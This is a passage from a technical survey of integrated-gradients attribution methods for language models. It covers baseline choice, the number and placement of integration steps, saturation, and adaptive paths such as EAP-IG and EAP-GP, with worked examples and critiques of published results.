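How much the baseline matters also depends on the path. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the probability of a predicted token among the layers, using a path that starts at a mean hidden state and then goes through the model's actual hidden states in order. Only the first segment uses the mean, so the choice of baseline affects only the first selected layer's score.

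Without a matched prompt or a suitable dataset, the researcher can set activations to zero, as Marks and colleagues did for data without pairs. Zero is a natural reference for a sparse feature, which is inactive on most tokens, but a poor one for a neuron or an attention head whose output is never close to zero. Shrinking a whole residual-stream vector to zero also has the rescaling problem described above.

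Another option is to average over many baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits Erion and colleagues with the version that draws the baselines from the data. The averaged scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. Averaging reduces the dependence on one arbitrary baseline, but it can hide disagreement between baselines. In the review example, the scores from "terrible" and "superb" average +0.195, although one is strongly positive and the other negative. Reporting the spread along with the average makes this disagreement visible. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests eight versions of IG that combine zero or mask baselines with two step counts and two kinds of output.

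### Starting from no attention

Self-attention attribution scales a layer's attention weights up from zero, so they sum to less than one until the end of the path. Halfway along, they sum to one half, which a softmax can never produce, and each head's output is half its full size. The baseline is therefore a layer whose heads output zero, rather than one whose heads attend to different tokens.

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a score. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens with values 1 and 3, and we want to explain the head's output of 1.2.

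| Baseline weights | Output at the baseline | Score for the first token | Score for the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention (0 and 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Uniform attention (0.5 and 0.5) | 2 | 0.4 | −1.2 |

With a baseline of zero attention, the second connection seems to raise the output slightly. With a uniform baseline, it gets a large negative score, because the head gives this token much less than an equal share of attention, which lowers the output. A uniform baseline can show the effect of *not* attending to a token, which a zero baseline cannot. Attention weights from a corrupted prompt can show this too. With either the uniform or the corrupted-prompt baseline, the weights sum to one at every point on the path because they do at both ends.

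Ouyang and colleagues criticise the zero baseline for a different reason. They argue that scores are comparable between inputs only if the baseline is a consistent, neutral state, and that removing attention in one place from a normal transformer does not produce such a state. Other attention heads are still active, and residual connections carry each token's vector around the attention layer, so the output can still depend heavily on the text. The scores then measure changes from a partly formed prediction that differs from one text to the next.

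The original method scales all the heads in a layer together, so the point about other heads applies only to heads in other layers. The point about residual connections applies in full. The scores still satisfy completeness, but their sum can't be read as the whole prediction.

Ouyang and colleagues address this by building a model for which the assumption is true. Their classifier has a single attention head and no residual connection around it. With the attention at zero, the later layers receive a vector of zeros whatever the input, so the output is always the same, which makes scores comparable across inputs. They measured this output at 0.424 and consider it reasonably neutral because it is near the middle of the range from 0 to 1. However, 0.424 may not be neutral for their data. About 34% of their examples contained a change of task, so a model with no information about the input would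 do best to predict roughly 0.34.

The remedy also requires training a new model, because an existing language model can't be expected to keep working without its residual connections. With an existing model, a researcher can instead run each text with the layer's attention set to zero and report that output next to the scores. If the output varies a lot between texts, comparing the scores across texts is unsafe.

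### Points that match no real text

Even with two good endpoints, the gradients at points between them can be unreliable. A vector halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token is not the embedding of any word, and the model was not trained on it, so the gradient there could be almost anything. Unfortunately, the gradients that correct for saturation tend to come from points far from the real input, as in the two-key head.

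Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. Starting from the word in the text, their algorithm does the following:

1. Look through the current word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space for one that lies roughly between the word and the baseline.
2. Adjust any coordinate of the neighbour that falls outside that range, and use the result as the next point on the path.
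3. Repeat from the neighbour until the path has enough points.
4. Multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products.

"Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models" tested its method on three BERT-type models and three sentiment classification datasets, with padding as the baseline. By its count, the method beat ordinary IG in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper attributes this to the shorter distance between the path and real words, but its own results give reason to doubt that explanation. It compared two rules for choosing a neighbour, and the one that stayed closer to real words in all nine combinations had worse comprehensiveness in eight of them. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted label's probability after deleting the top-scoring 20% of words.

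Enguehard repeated the comparison with both padding and mask baselines. He also tested his own method, sequential IG, which moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and keeps all the others fixed. These are the comprehensiveness results for BERT on the SST-2 dataset, where higher is better:

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Input times a single gradient (no baseline) | 0.092 | 0.092 |
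| Ordinary IG | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Replacing the padding baseline with a mask baseline helped ordinary IG more than following real words did, and put it ahead of discretized IG. This suggests that much of discretized IG's earlier advantage came from a poor baseline.

The same problem affects the results of Sinha Roy and Kundu. Their method spaces points evenly along the straight line and picks a real word near each one. It had better comprehensiveness than ordinary and discretized IG in almost every comparison, but they also changed the baseline to a mask. Their figures for ordinary IG on SST-2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which were obtained with padding. Enguehard's ordinary IG with a mask has higher comprehensiveness than their method in all six model and dataset combinations that the two papers share, though the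 samples of one dataset differed.

Word-based paths can also violate completeness badly in practice, because they move in large jumps. For BERT on the IMDb film reviews, Sinha Roy and Kundu found a median error of 110% for discretized IG and 15% for their own method. These jumps are especially risky when attention is saturated. If one word gives the two-key head a score gap of 7 and the next word a gap of −7, the gradient is about 0.0009 at both. The estimated change in the attention weight is 0.013, but the true change is 0.998.

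Sequential IG keeps the rest of the sentence intact, and it did best in most of Enguehard's tests. However, completeness now applies to each word separately. Before the final rescaling, a word's score is

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}=F(\text{text})-F(\text{text with word } i \text{ masked}),$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the embedding. This is just the effect of masking the word, which anyone can measure exactly with one extra run of the model and no gradients. Enguehard reports that sequential IG took about five days to score 2,000 film reviews with BERT on one graphics processor. For ranking words, masking them one by one should give nearly the same answer much faster. It also explains why the method does well on tests that remove words. The integral is worth computing only for finer questions, such as how the effect of one word divides among the components inside the model.

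Masking one word at a time, with or without the integral, misses redundancy. If a review contains both "hideous" and "confusing", removing either one alone may hardly change the prediction. Ordinary IG moves both words from the baseline to the input together, so it can give credit to both.

All these tests used small classifiers. For models that generate text, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared IG with the input times a single gradient on six language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. The test replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. IG did clearly worse in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, about equally well in five, and better in one. For Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the fall was less than half as large with IG. Unreliable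 gradients on blended embeddings could explain IG's weaker results, but so could approximating the integral with only 20 points. The comparison doesn't vary the baseline, so it can't show how much that choice matters. It does show that integrating over input embeddings doesn't always give better word scores in a modern language model.

### A procedure for choosing

1. To explain why the model treats two prompts differently, use the corrupted prompt, provided that the two align token by token. List what the prompts share, because the scores will not cover it.
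2. To explain internal activations without a matched prompt, use the mean over a dataset of similar texts, with a separate mean for each position if the texts follow a template. For sparse features, zero is a reasonable substitute.
3. To score the words of a single text in a model trained with a mask token, use the mask and leave the special tokens unchanged. If a ranking of individual words is enough, mask them one at a time and skip the integral.
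4. To score words in a model without a mask token, replace them with words from several comparable texts, and report the spread of the scores as well as the average. Treat results from zero embeddings or padding as provisional.
5. To score attention connections, use the corrupted prompt's attention weights if there is a matched pair, and uniform attention if there is not. Use zero attention only to ask what the layer's output contributes as a whole.
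6. In every case, run the model at the baseline and record its output. Then repeat the analysis with a second plausible baseline, and be wary of any score that changes sign.

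## Choosing the number and placement of steps, and what they cost

An integration path starts at the baseline, and the researcher must choose how many gradients to compute along it and at which points. Published work uses from 5 to 1,000 steps. More steps take more compute, but too few can leave a saturated head with a score near zero, which is the error that integration is supposed to correct.

### Where to take each gradient

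A numerical approximation divides the path into $m$ equal intervals, takes a gradient for each one and averages them. Suppose the score gap in the two-key head again rises from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 8 on the clean one. With five steps, each interval covers 1.6 units of the gap. The true change in attention weight is 0.4997, and the estimate depends on where in each interval the gradient comes from:

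- The end nearest the clean input (gaps of 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8) gives 0.300.
- The end nearest the baseline (0, 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4) gives 0.699.
- The midpoint (0.8, 2.4, 4.0, 5.6 and 7.2) gives 0.4996.
- The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends, gives 0.4997. It needs six gradients instead of five.

The gradient falls steadily along this path, from 0.25 to almost zero. The clean end therefore has the smallest gradient in every interval and the baseline end has the largest. The error of either rule is roughly

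$$\frac{\text{length of the path}}{2m}\times(\text{difference between the gradients at its two ends}),$$

which here is $\frac{8}{2m}\times 0.25=\frac1m$. An endpoint rule would need about 40 steps to get within 5% of the true value.

Once the intervals are narrow enough, doubling $m$ halves the error of an endpoint rule but divides the error of the midpoint or trapezoidal rule by four. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints in its version of EAP-IG for this reason. Switching from endpoints to midpoints requires no additional gradients.

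The near-perfect results above are partly luck, because the sigmoid's gradient peaks at a gap of exactly 0 and is therefore flat there. If the gap goes from 1 to 9 instead, the true change is 0.269. Five midpoints give 0.258, an error of 4%, and the trapezoidal rule gives 0.289, an error of 8%. The endpoint rules are still far worse, at 0.132 and 0.447.

### Sharper attention needs more steps

The next table keeps the corrupted gap at 0 and makes the clean attention sharper. The true change is 0.4997 in the first column and 0.5000 in the others.

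| Position of the gradient in each interval | Gap 8, 5 steps | Gap 16, 5 steps | Gap 40, 5 steps | Gap 40, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean end | 0.300 | 0.126 | 0.003 | 0.251 |
| Baseline end | 0.699 | 0.926 | 2.003 | 0.751 |
| Midpoint | 0.4996 | 0.474 | 0.141 | 0.499 |
| Trapezoidal | 0.4997 | 0.526 | 1.003 | 0.501 |

When the gap is 40, five clean-side steps miss almost the whole effect. They fall at gaps of 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40, and the softmax is already saturated at 8. No rule works well here with five steps, because each interval covers eight units of the gap and the steep part of the sigmoid covers only a few.

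The number of steps has to grow with the gap. When the corrupted gap is 0, keeping the error within 5% takes an endpoint rule about five times as many steps as the clean gap, or 200 steps for a gap of 40. A midpoint rule needs only about a third as many steps as the clean gap, or 13. A gap of 40 is extreme, but a gap of 16 may not be. It means a weight of about $10^{-7}$ on the other token, and Duvvuri and Dhillon found that about 20% of the attention weights in their model were smaller than that.

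Placing more points near the baseline would help in this example. But in a real model, heads switch between tokens at different places on the path, so equal spacing is a sensible default.

### How many steps researchers use

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because the network was highly nonlinear. Self-attention attribution uses 20 steps, the sparse-feature method uses 10, and EAP-IG uses 5.

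Hanna and colleagues tested whether five steps are enough for EAP-IG. They built circuits for indirect object identification, greater-than and gender bias with 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 steps, and compared them with circuits from EAP, which is equivalent to using one step. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits on greater-than. With three or more, faithfulness was similar on all three tasks, and they chose five to leave a margin for error.

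This was a fairly weak test of whether the step count matters. On indirect object identification and gender bias, EAP-IG had little advantage over EAP, so the step count could not make much difference. On subject–verb agreement and hypernymy, where integration helped most, the experiments compared two steps with five but did not try more.

They offer two possible reasons why so few steps are enough. EAP-IG may not need an accurate integral, since its circuits are faithful even though its scores are poor estimates of the effects of patching. A clean prompt is also probably much closer to its corrupted version than an image is to the all-black baseline common in computer vision, which makes the path shorter.

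An inaccurate integral is harmless only if it preserves the ranking of the important edges, and saturation can change that ranking. With five clean-side steps, a head with a gap of 16 scores 0.126 and a head with a gap of 2 scores 0.351, although the true effect is larger for the gap of 16. The similarity of the prompts is a better reason for confidence, because it means that most heads change little along the path. But the heads that respond to the difference between the prompts may still change a lot, and those heads matter most to the circuit.

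Comparing edge scores at 5 and 50 steps would help distinguish the two explanations. If the path is short enough, the scores should barely change. If accuracy is unimportant, the scores could change considerably while the circuits remain equally faithful.

### Using only the two ends

If three blends of the prompts are enough, it is natural to ask whether EAP-IG needs blends at all. At Neel Nanda's suggestion, Hanna and colleagues tried averaging the gradients on the clean prompt $s$ and the corrupted prompt $s'$:

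$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\left(\tfrac12\nabla_v L(s)+\tfrac12\nabla_v L(s')\right).$$

Across the six tasks, five-step EAP-IG beat this simple average only on subject–verb agreement. The average also did better than two-step EAP-IG, which uses the same number of gradients but takes them on the clean prompt and a half-and-half blend.

The two-key head suggests why. The corrupted gap is 0 in every row of this table:

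| Clean gap | True change | Two-step EAP-IG | Five-step EAP-IG | Average of the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.355 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 0.388 | 0.535 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.072 | 0.300 | 1.001 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.126 | 2.000 |

The average overestimates the effect of sharp attention, but its estimates rise with the gap, as the true effect does. Both versions of EAP-IG, by contrast, eventually rank the sharpest heads lower. When searching for a circuit, overestimating a head's effect is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

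Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints fails when both gradients are near zero. Suppose the head attends to one name on the clean prompt, with a gap of 8, and to the other name on the corrupted prompt, with a gap of −8. The true change in weight is 0.999, but the average gives 0.005 because it doesn't sample the region where the head switches between names. Five EAP-IG steps give 0.947. A task that requires choosing between two names could easily contain such heads, so the average is better as a quick first pass than as a replacement for integrating along the path.

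Hanna and colleagues also compared EAP-IG with two other ways of interpolating. Interpolating activations at one place at a time, as Marks and colleagues do for sparse features, worked about as well but took longer. The version in AutoCircuit, a library by Miller and colleagues, interpolates every component's output in the same run. It did worse on every task except indirect object identification, probably in part because the corruption compounds with depth. In a chain of three linear components, interpolating halfway at each one leaves half of the clean signal after the first component, a quarter after the second and an eighth after the third.

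Changing the path can also make the results worse. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared EAP-IG with EAP-GP, a later variant whose path is intended to reduce saturation, on two models and two tasks. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits every time, including when the circuits came from a search that keeps the edges connected.

### Two meanings of "one step"

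Published formulas for EAP-IG differ in which end of the path they include. Hanna and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, sum from $k=1$ to $m$, which includes the clean prompt but not the corrupted one. Li and Subramani sum from 0 to $m-1$, which does the opposite. With one step, the original formula therefore uses only the clean gradient, and Li and Subramani's uses only the corrupted gradient. Both papers use $m=5$, but the two formulas still give different results for the head with a gap of 8, 0.300 and 0.699 respectively.

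The same discrepancy affects methods that interpolate activations. Marks and colleagues sum from 0 to $N-1$, while Arora and colleagues, who build on their code, write the sum from 1 to $n$. A paper's formula may not match its code, so anyone replicating a result should check which points the code uses and report them.

The placement of the steps also matters if the loss is KL divergence, whose gradient on the clean prompt is zero. In the earlier example with a loss of $x^2$, five clean-side steps gave 0.8 instead of the true value of 1. Five baseline-side steps give 1.2, and five midpoints give exactly 1.

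### Counting the passes

EAP-IG needs $m$ forward and backward passes on the blends, plus a forward pass to store the corrupted activations. The last blend is the clean prompt, so its forward pass can also supply the clean activations. The number of passes depends on $m$ but not on the number of edges.

In *MIB*'s notation, the number of passes grows as $O(Z)$ for blended inputs and $O(Z\cdot L)$ for interpolated activations, where $Z$ is the number of steps and $L$ the number of layers. With interpolated activations, a 12-layer model in which each feedforward block reads the attention output has 25 places to interpolate (the embeddings, 12 attention layers and 12 feedforward blocks), or 37 if the method also scores the residual stream after each layer.

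| Method, for one pair of prompts | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the two ends | 2 | 2 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 6 | 5 |
| EAP-IG, 20 steps | 21 | 20 |
| Interpolated activations, 25 places, 5 steps | 127 | 125 |
| Interpolated activations, 37 places, 10 steps | 372 | 370 |
| Patching every edge of GPT-2 Small | About 32,500 | 0 |

An efficient implementation can roughly halve the computation needed to interpolate activations. Everything before the interpolated activations stays the same across steps, so each forward pass can start at those activations and each backward pass can stop there. Switching off weight gradients, which none of these methods use, also reduces the arithmetic in a backward pass from about twice that of a forward pass to about the same amount.

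The trapezoidal rule is worth using with EAP-IG because it adds only one backward pass, which computes the gradient at the corrupted prompt. The program already runs the forward pass on that prompt. For the head with a gap of 8, the extra gradient raises the five-step estimate from 0.300 to 0.4997.

Extra passes don't guarantee better circuits. *MIB* compared EAP with both kinds of integration by measuring the area between each method's faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1, where lower is better. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, blending inputs cut this area from 0.15 to 0.02, and interpolating activations cut it to 0.01. On the harder of two sets of science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the area rose from 0.18 with EAP to 0.22 with blended inputs and 0.37 with interpolated activations, the method that takes the most compute. *MIB* used five steps throughout, and more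 might have helped.

Total compute grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so with fixed compute, using more prompts means using fewer steps. Adding prompts averages out random variation between examples, but it can't correct an integration rule that underestimates every saturated head. One remedy is to shift all $m$ points by the same random fraction of an interval, drawing a new shift for each pair of prompts. This makes each pair's score noisier but removes the systematic error on average, without extra compute.

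### Memory and batching

The steps do not depend on one another, so a program can run them one at a time or, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, in batches. Batching does not change the total arithmetic. It uses a graphics processor more efficiently when the model and prompts are small, but it multiplies activation memory by the number of steps in the batch.

Attention weights can take up most of that memory for long prompts, because their number grows with the square of the prompt length. For 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 Small has about 151 million attention weights, which take 0.6 GB at four bytes each. If the program stores all of these weights, backpropagating through 20 steps at once takes 12 GB for them, while running the steps one at a time needs only 0.6 GB.

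The program also doesn't need to store the gradients from every step. An edge's score is the sender's difference times an average gradient, so it can compute the product after each step, add it to the edge's running total and discard the gradient. For GPT-2 Small, this means storing only 32,491 totals, one for each edge.

### When to stop adding steps

The safest way to choose $m$ is to keep doubling it until the results stop changing:

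1. Take a small sample of prompts and compute the scores with five intervals, preferably with the trapezoidal rule.
2. Double the number of intervals. The old points remain valid, so only the new midpoints need gradients. Going from 5 to 40 intervals in this way takes 41 gradients in total.
3. Compare the top-ranked items in the two sets of scores, looking at about as many as the circuit will contain. Small changes far down the ranking do not matter.
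4. Where completeness applies, compare the sum of the scores with the actual difference in output between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and raising $m$ if the two do not roughly match. Their figure of 5% is a reasonable target.
5. Stop when both the top of the ranking and the completeness gap are stable, and use that $m$ for the full dataset.

Completeness holds for a whole layer in self-attention attribution and for sparse features at one place in the model. EAP-IG scores don't satisfy it in general, except for those of the edges that leave the embeddings, because the embeddings move in a straight line and their entire effect passes through those edges. GPT-2 Small has 445 such edges, and with enough steps their scores must add up to the loss on the corrupted prompt minus the loss on the clean one. Checking this sum takes no extra passes. It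 shows whether the blends are close enough together to follow the loss as a whole, but not whether every head's score is accurate.

Both checks are necessary, because each can pass when the scores are wrong. For the head with a gap of 40, clean-side estimates with one, two and four steps are 0.0000, 0.0000 and 0.0005. These look stable only because every point lies in the flat region, and the completeness gap would reveal the missing effect. The total can also be right because errors in individual scores cancel, but then the ranking will probably change when $m$ doubles.

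## When gradients stay flat along the path

Researchers use the word "saturation" for two different problems along a path, and adding steps solves only one of them. In the first, the gradients are close to zero over a stretch of the path. The exact integral is still correct, but the steps in that stretch are wasted. Adding steps helps when a head's attention changes within a narrow part of the path, because some of the new points eventually land there. In the second, the output is flat but the individual gradients are large and cancel out. These gradients can change the ranking of the scores no matter how many steps are used.

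### When the gradients are zero

The first problem occurs in the head that switches between two names, whose score gap is −8 on the corrupted prompt and 8 on the clean one. The head is saturated on both prompts, so averaging the gradients at these two ends missed almost all of the 0.9993 change in its attention weight.

Almost all of the change in the weight happens in the middle three fifths of the path. The middle fifth accounts for 0.664 of it, and the fifths on either side account for 0.160 each. The first and last fifths contribute only 0.008 each, which is correct because the weight changes very little there.

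Five clean-side steps came within about 5% of the true change, although only the two at gaps of −1.6 and 1.6 contributed much. Wasting steps where the gradient is near zero matters more when attention is sharper. If the gap goes from −40 to 40, five steps give 0.011 and 40 steps give 1.002, compared with a true change of 1.

A different path would not help with this head. Only one variable changes, so every path from −8 to 8 has the same integral. The choice of path matters only when several variables change, because the path then affects how the total is divided among them.

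### When the output is flat but the gradients are large

At each point on a straight path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the variables' contributions:

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha}=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the output is flat, this sum is zero, but its individual terms may not be. Large terms that cancel can still be accurate. For $F=x_1+5x_2-5x_3$, with every variable going from 0 to 1, IG gives scores of 1, 5 and −5. The score for $x_2$ is accurate because patching $x_2$ alone back to 0 lowers the output by 5.

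The scores mislead when the cancelling gradients exist only at points between the two ends. An artificial example is

$$F=h(x_1)+12\,x_1(1-x_1)(x_2-x_3),$$

where $h$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1/3, then stays flat. The baseline is $(0,0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1,1)$. On the straight line between them $x_2$ equals $x_3$, so the second term is always zero and the output follows $h$. Patching $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone has no effect at either end, because $x_1(1-x_1)$ is zero there. But IG gives $x_2$ a score of 2 and $x_3$ a score of −2, and only 1 to $x_1$, which is responsible for the whole change. About three-quarters of the score for $x_2$ comes from the part of the path where the output is flat. The scores add up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem.

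In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much flat regions contribute in three image classifiers. For each of 2,500 images, they found the first point on the path where the output had made 90% of its total change and computed separate attributions for the parts before and after it. By completeness, the early attributions add up to 90% of the change and the late ones to 10%.

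| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path before the 90% point | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Size of the late attributions relative to the early ones | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Similarity of early attributions to the whole | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of late attributions to the whole | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of early and late attributions | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

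The similarities are cosines, so 1 means two sets of attributions are proportional and 0 means they are unrelated. In all three models, the final attributions are more similar to those from the flat part of the path than to those from the part where most of the change happens.

The late attributions were also less useful. Miglani and colleagues set pixels to zero in order of their scores, once with the highest first and once with the lowest first, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the early attributions, 0.157 with the late ones and 0.249 with both combined. The order was the same for the other two models, and the early attributions also changed less when random noise altered the image slightly. But the early attributions alone scored only 11% to 17% higher than the two combined. The late attributions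 still ranked pixels usefully, so they aren't pure noise.

These results come from convolutional networks with an all-zero baseline. A path between two similar prompts is shorter and may behave differently. In a transformer, a saturated softmax mainly causes the first problem, because every derivative through the attention scores is close to zero. Gradients still flow through the value vectors and other components, so a path through the whole model can have both problems.

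The choice of output matters too. Miglani and colleagues explained the logit of the correct class. Explaining the probability $p$ of that class instead multiplies the logit's gradient by $p(1-p)$, which suppresses gradients late in the path if the model becomes nearly certain but has much less effect if $p$ levels off at, say, 0.6.

### Keeping or reweighting part of the path

The simplest fix, which Miglani and colleagues call Split IG, is to keep only the attributions from the early part of the path. It needs no extra runs of the model, because the forward passes already give the output at each point. The attributions it keeps add up to 90% of the change in output, and rescaling them restores the total.

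Split IG removes a flat stretch only at the end of the path. For the head that goes from −8 to 8, the 90% point comes 64% of the way along, so the part it keeps still includes the flat start. Keeping only the part between 5% and 95% of the change would remove both flat stretches. Neither rule suits an output that overshoots and comes back, because the first crossing of a threshold is then a poor guide to where the change ends.

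Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use a continuous weight instead of a cut. They multiply the gradient at each point by the rate at which the output is changing there:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Points where the output is flat now contribute nothing. The weight takes little extra compute, since it is the sum of contributions that the gradient already provides. But the method needs many points in the region where the output changes quickly. Walker and colleagues therefore find that region by running the model at evenly spaced points, then place most of the gradient points there. This adds about one forward pass per step. In their illustration, 50 steps placed this way gave attributions as good as 600 evenly spaced ones. They report better results than IG, Split IG and two adaptive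 paths on ImageNet, in tests that insert or delete pixels.

They also say that the method keeps the axioms of IG, including completeness, but the formula does not support this. Adding up the scores over all variables gives

$$\sum_i\mathrm{IDG}_i=\int_0^1\left(\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\right)^2d\alpha,$$

which generally differs from the change in output. For the head that goes from −8 to 8, it is 2.67 instead of 0.9993, and it increases further as attention gets sharper. In an average over many prompts, those with an abrupt change would count too much. The signs can also be wrong. A component that pushes the output down while the output is falling gets a positive score, because both factors are negative. Rescaling each prompt's scores to the correct total fixes their overall size, but it can't fix the signs if the output both rises and falls along the path.

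The next table applies these methods to the artificial example. It also includes guided IG, which changes the path.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching the variable alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| IG | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Split IG, up to the 90% point | 0.90 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.90 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 3.00 | 1.56 | −1.56 | 3.00 |
| Guided IG | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

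Split IG and integrated decision gradients both rank $x_1$ first, but they give substantial scores to two variables that have no effect on their own.

### Paths that depend on the model

Guided IG moves the variables with the smallest gradients first, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. In the example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have zero gradients at the baseline, so they move to 1 before $x_1$ leaves 0. They get no credit, and $x_1$ gets all of it. The path still runs from the baseline to the input, so completeness holds, but each step depends on the gradient from the previous step, so the steps cannot run as a batch.

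Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, let the path determine the baseline as well. Their method starts at the input and repeatedly moves the current point in the direction that brings its internal representation closest to that of a reference input from another class. The point where the path stops becomes the baseline. The score multiplies the gradient of the output at each point by the step taken there, so it is a proper path integral. It satisfies completeness for the change between the input and the baseline, which may be far from the reference. Each step needs a gradient of the output and another of the distance between representations.

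Zhuo and Ge's small example shows that an adaptive path can measure something different from patching. The function is $\max(x_1,\,x_2-1)$, with input $(3,3)$ and reference $(0,0)$. Ordinary IG gives $x_2$ a score of zero, which they consider counterintuitive. Their path lowers $x_1$ until $x_2$ affects the output, so $x_2$ gets some credit. But patching $x_2$ alone from 3 to 0 leaves the output at 3, so zero is the right score for that intervention. The new score may be useful for finding backups, but it isn't a better estimate of the effect of patching.

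The evidence that an adaptive path helps with language is weak. One test adds the parts of the input with the highest attributions first, and a higher score is better. On ImageNet, IG², which uses an adaptive path, scored 0.656 and ordinary IG scored 0.476. On TREC, a question-classification dataset, IG² scored 0.942 and ordinary IG scored 0.937. A straight path with baselines drawn from real data scored 0.940 on TREC, so the adaptive path added almost nothing there.

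Kim and colleagues avoid the extra gradients by building the path from the difference between the input and the baseline. They arrange this difference as a matrix, use singular value decomposition to split it into patterns of decreasing size, and add the largest patterns first. The endpoints are unchanged, so completeness still holds. They say that this does not guarantee faithful attributions and that the method suits natural images best. It would not help in many circuit experiments, where the two prompts differ in a single token. The matrix of embedding differences then has only one non-zero row and therefore only one pattern, so the path is the usual straight line.

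### An adaptive path for circuit edges

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) adapted IG²'s path to edges. They started with an edge in GPT-2 Small. On indirect object identification, its gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the EAP-IG path.

The head that goes from −8 to 8 has the same pattern, and its integral is correct. A zero gradient adds nothing to a score, although Zhang and colleagues define saturation effects as scores that accumulate where the gradient is close to zero. Flat ends can still distort EAP-IG scores, because EAP-IG averages the gradient separately from the change in the sender's output. Suppose the sender's output changes from 0 to 1 within the middle three-fifths of the path, where the gradient is 1, and the gradient is 0 elsewhere. EAP-IG gives 0.6, because the flat ends lower the average gradient, while the chain-rule score gives 1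 on the same straight path.

EAP-GP changes the path instead. It starts at the clean activation $\gamma_0$ and takes $k$ steps, with $k=5$ in the main experiments:

$$\gamma_{j+1}=\gamma_j-\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{\gamma_j}\big\lVert G(\gamma_j)-G(\text{corrupted})\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $G$ is the model's output, so each step goes in the direction that most quickly brings the output closer to its corrupted value. Apart from its sign, the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

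$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}GP}(u,v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_v L(\gamma_j).$$

EAP-GP multiplies every gradient by the same total difference, so it does not compute a path integral. IG² multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point. The two calculations agree on a straight line with equal steps, but can differ on a curved path.

The update rule also does not ensure that the path ends at the corrupted activation, although Zhang and colleagues state that it does. The steps are directed toward the corrupted output, which many different activations could produce, and each step has a length of 1 however far away the target is. In the two-key head with a clean gap of 8 and a corrupted gap of 0, five steps reach gaps of 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The score is 0.117, compared with 0.300 for EAP-IG and a true change of 0.4997. If the corrupted value is only 1.5 away, the path overshoots,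 and its points alternate between 0.5 short of the target and 0.5 past it. Because the step length is fixed, the result depends on the activation's units, which is not true of ordinary IG.

In EAP-GP, adding steps lengthens the path instead of dividing it more finely. That could explain why faithfulness sometimes fell with more than five steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the path becomes unstable near the corrupted input, and that selecting edges by absolute score may include some that harm performance.

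A more serious concern is that the steepest direction can avoid the saturated head. Suppose the output is the weight of the two-key head plus $0.1y$, where the gap goes from 8 to 0, $y$ goes from 5 to 0, and the path can change each independently. At the clean point, the gradient is 0.000335 for the gap and 0.1 for $y$, so the path changes almost only $y$. After five steps, $y$ is close to 0 and the gap is still about 7.98. The gap therefore gets a score of 0.0027, the same as from a single gradient at the clean point. A straight path would move both together and give the gap 0.300. In a real model, one embedding may affect both terms, which would make the separation less clean, but a rule that follows the gradient generally moves a component very little when its gradient is close to zero.

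### Reported gains and attempts to repeat them

EAP-IG finds good circuits even though it isn't a path integral, and EAP-GP could still do the same. Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-GP on six tasks and three sizes of GPT-2. The table gives EAP-GP's faithfulness minus EAP-IG's, in percentage points, for circuits with about 2.5% of the edges.

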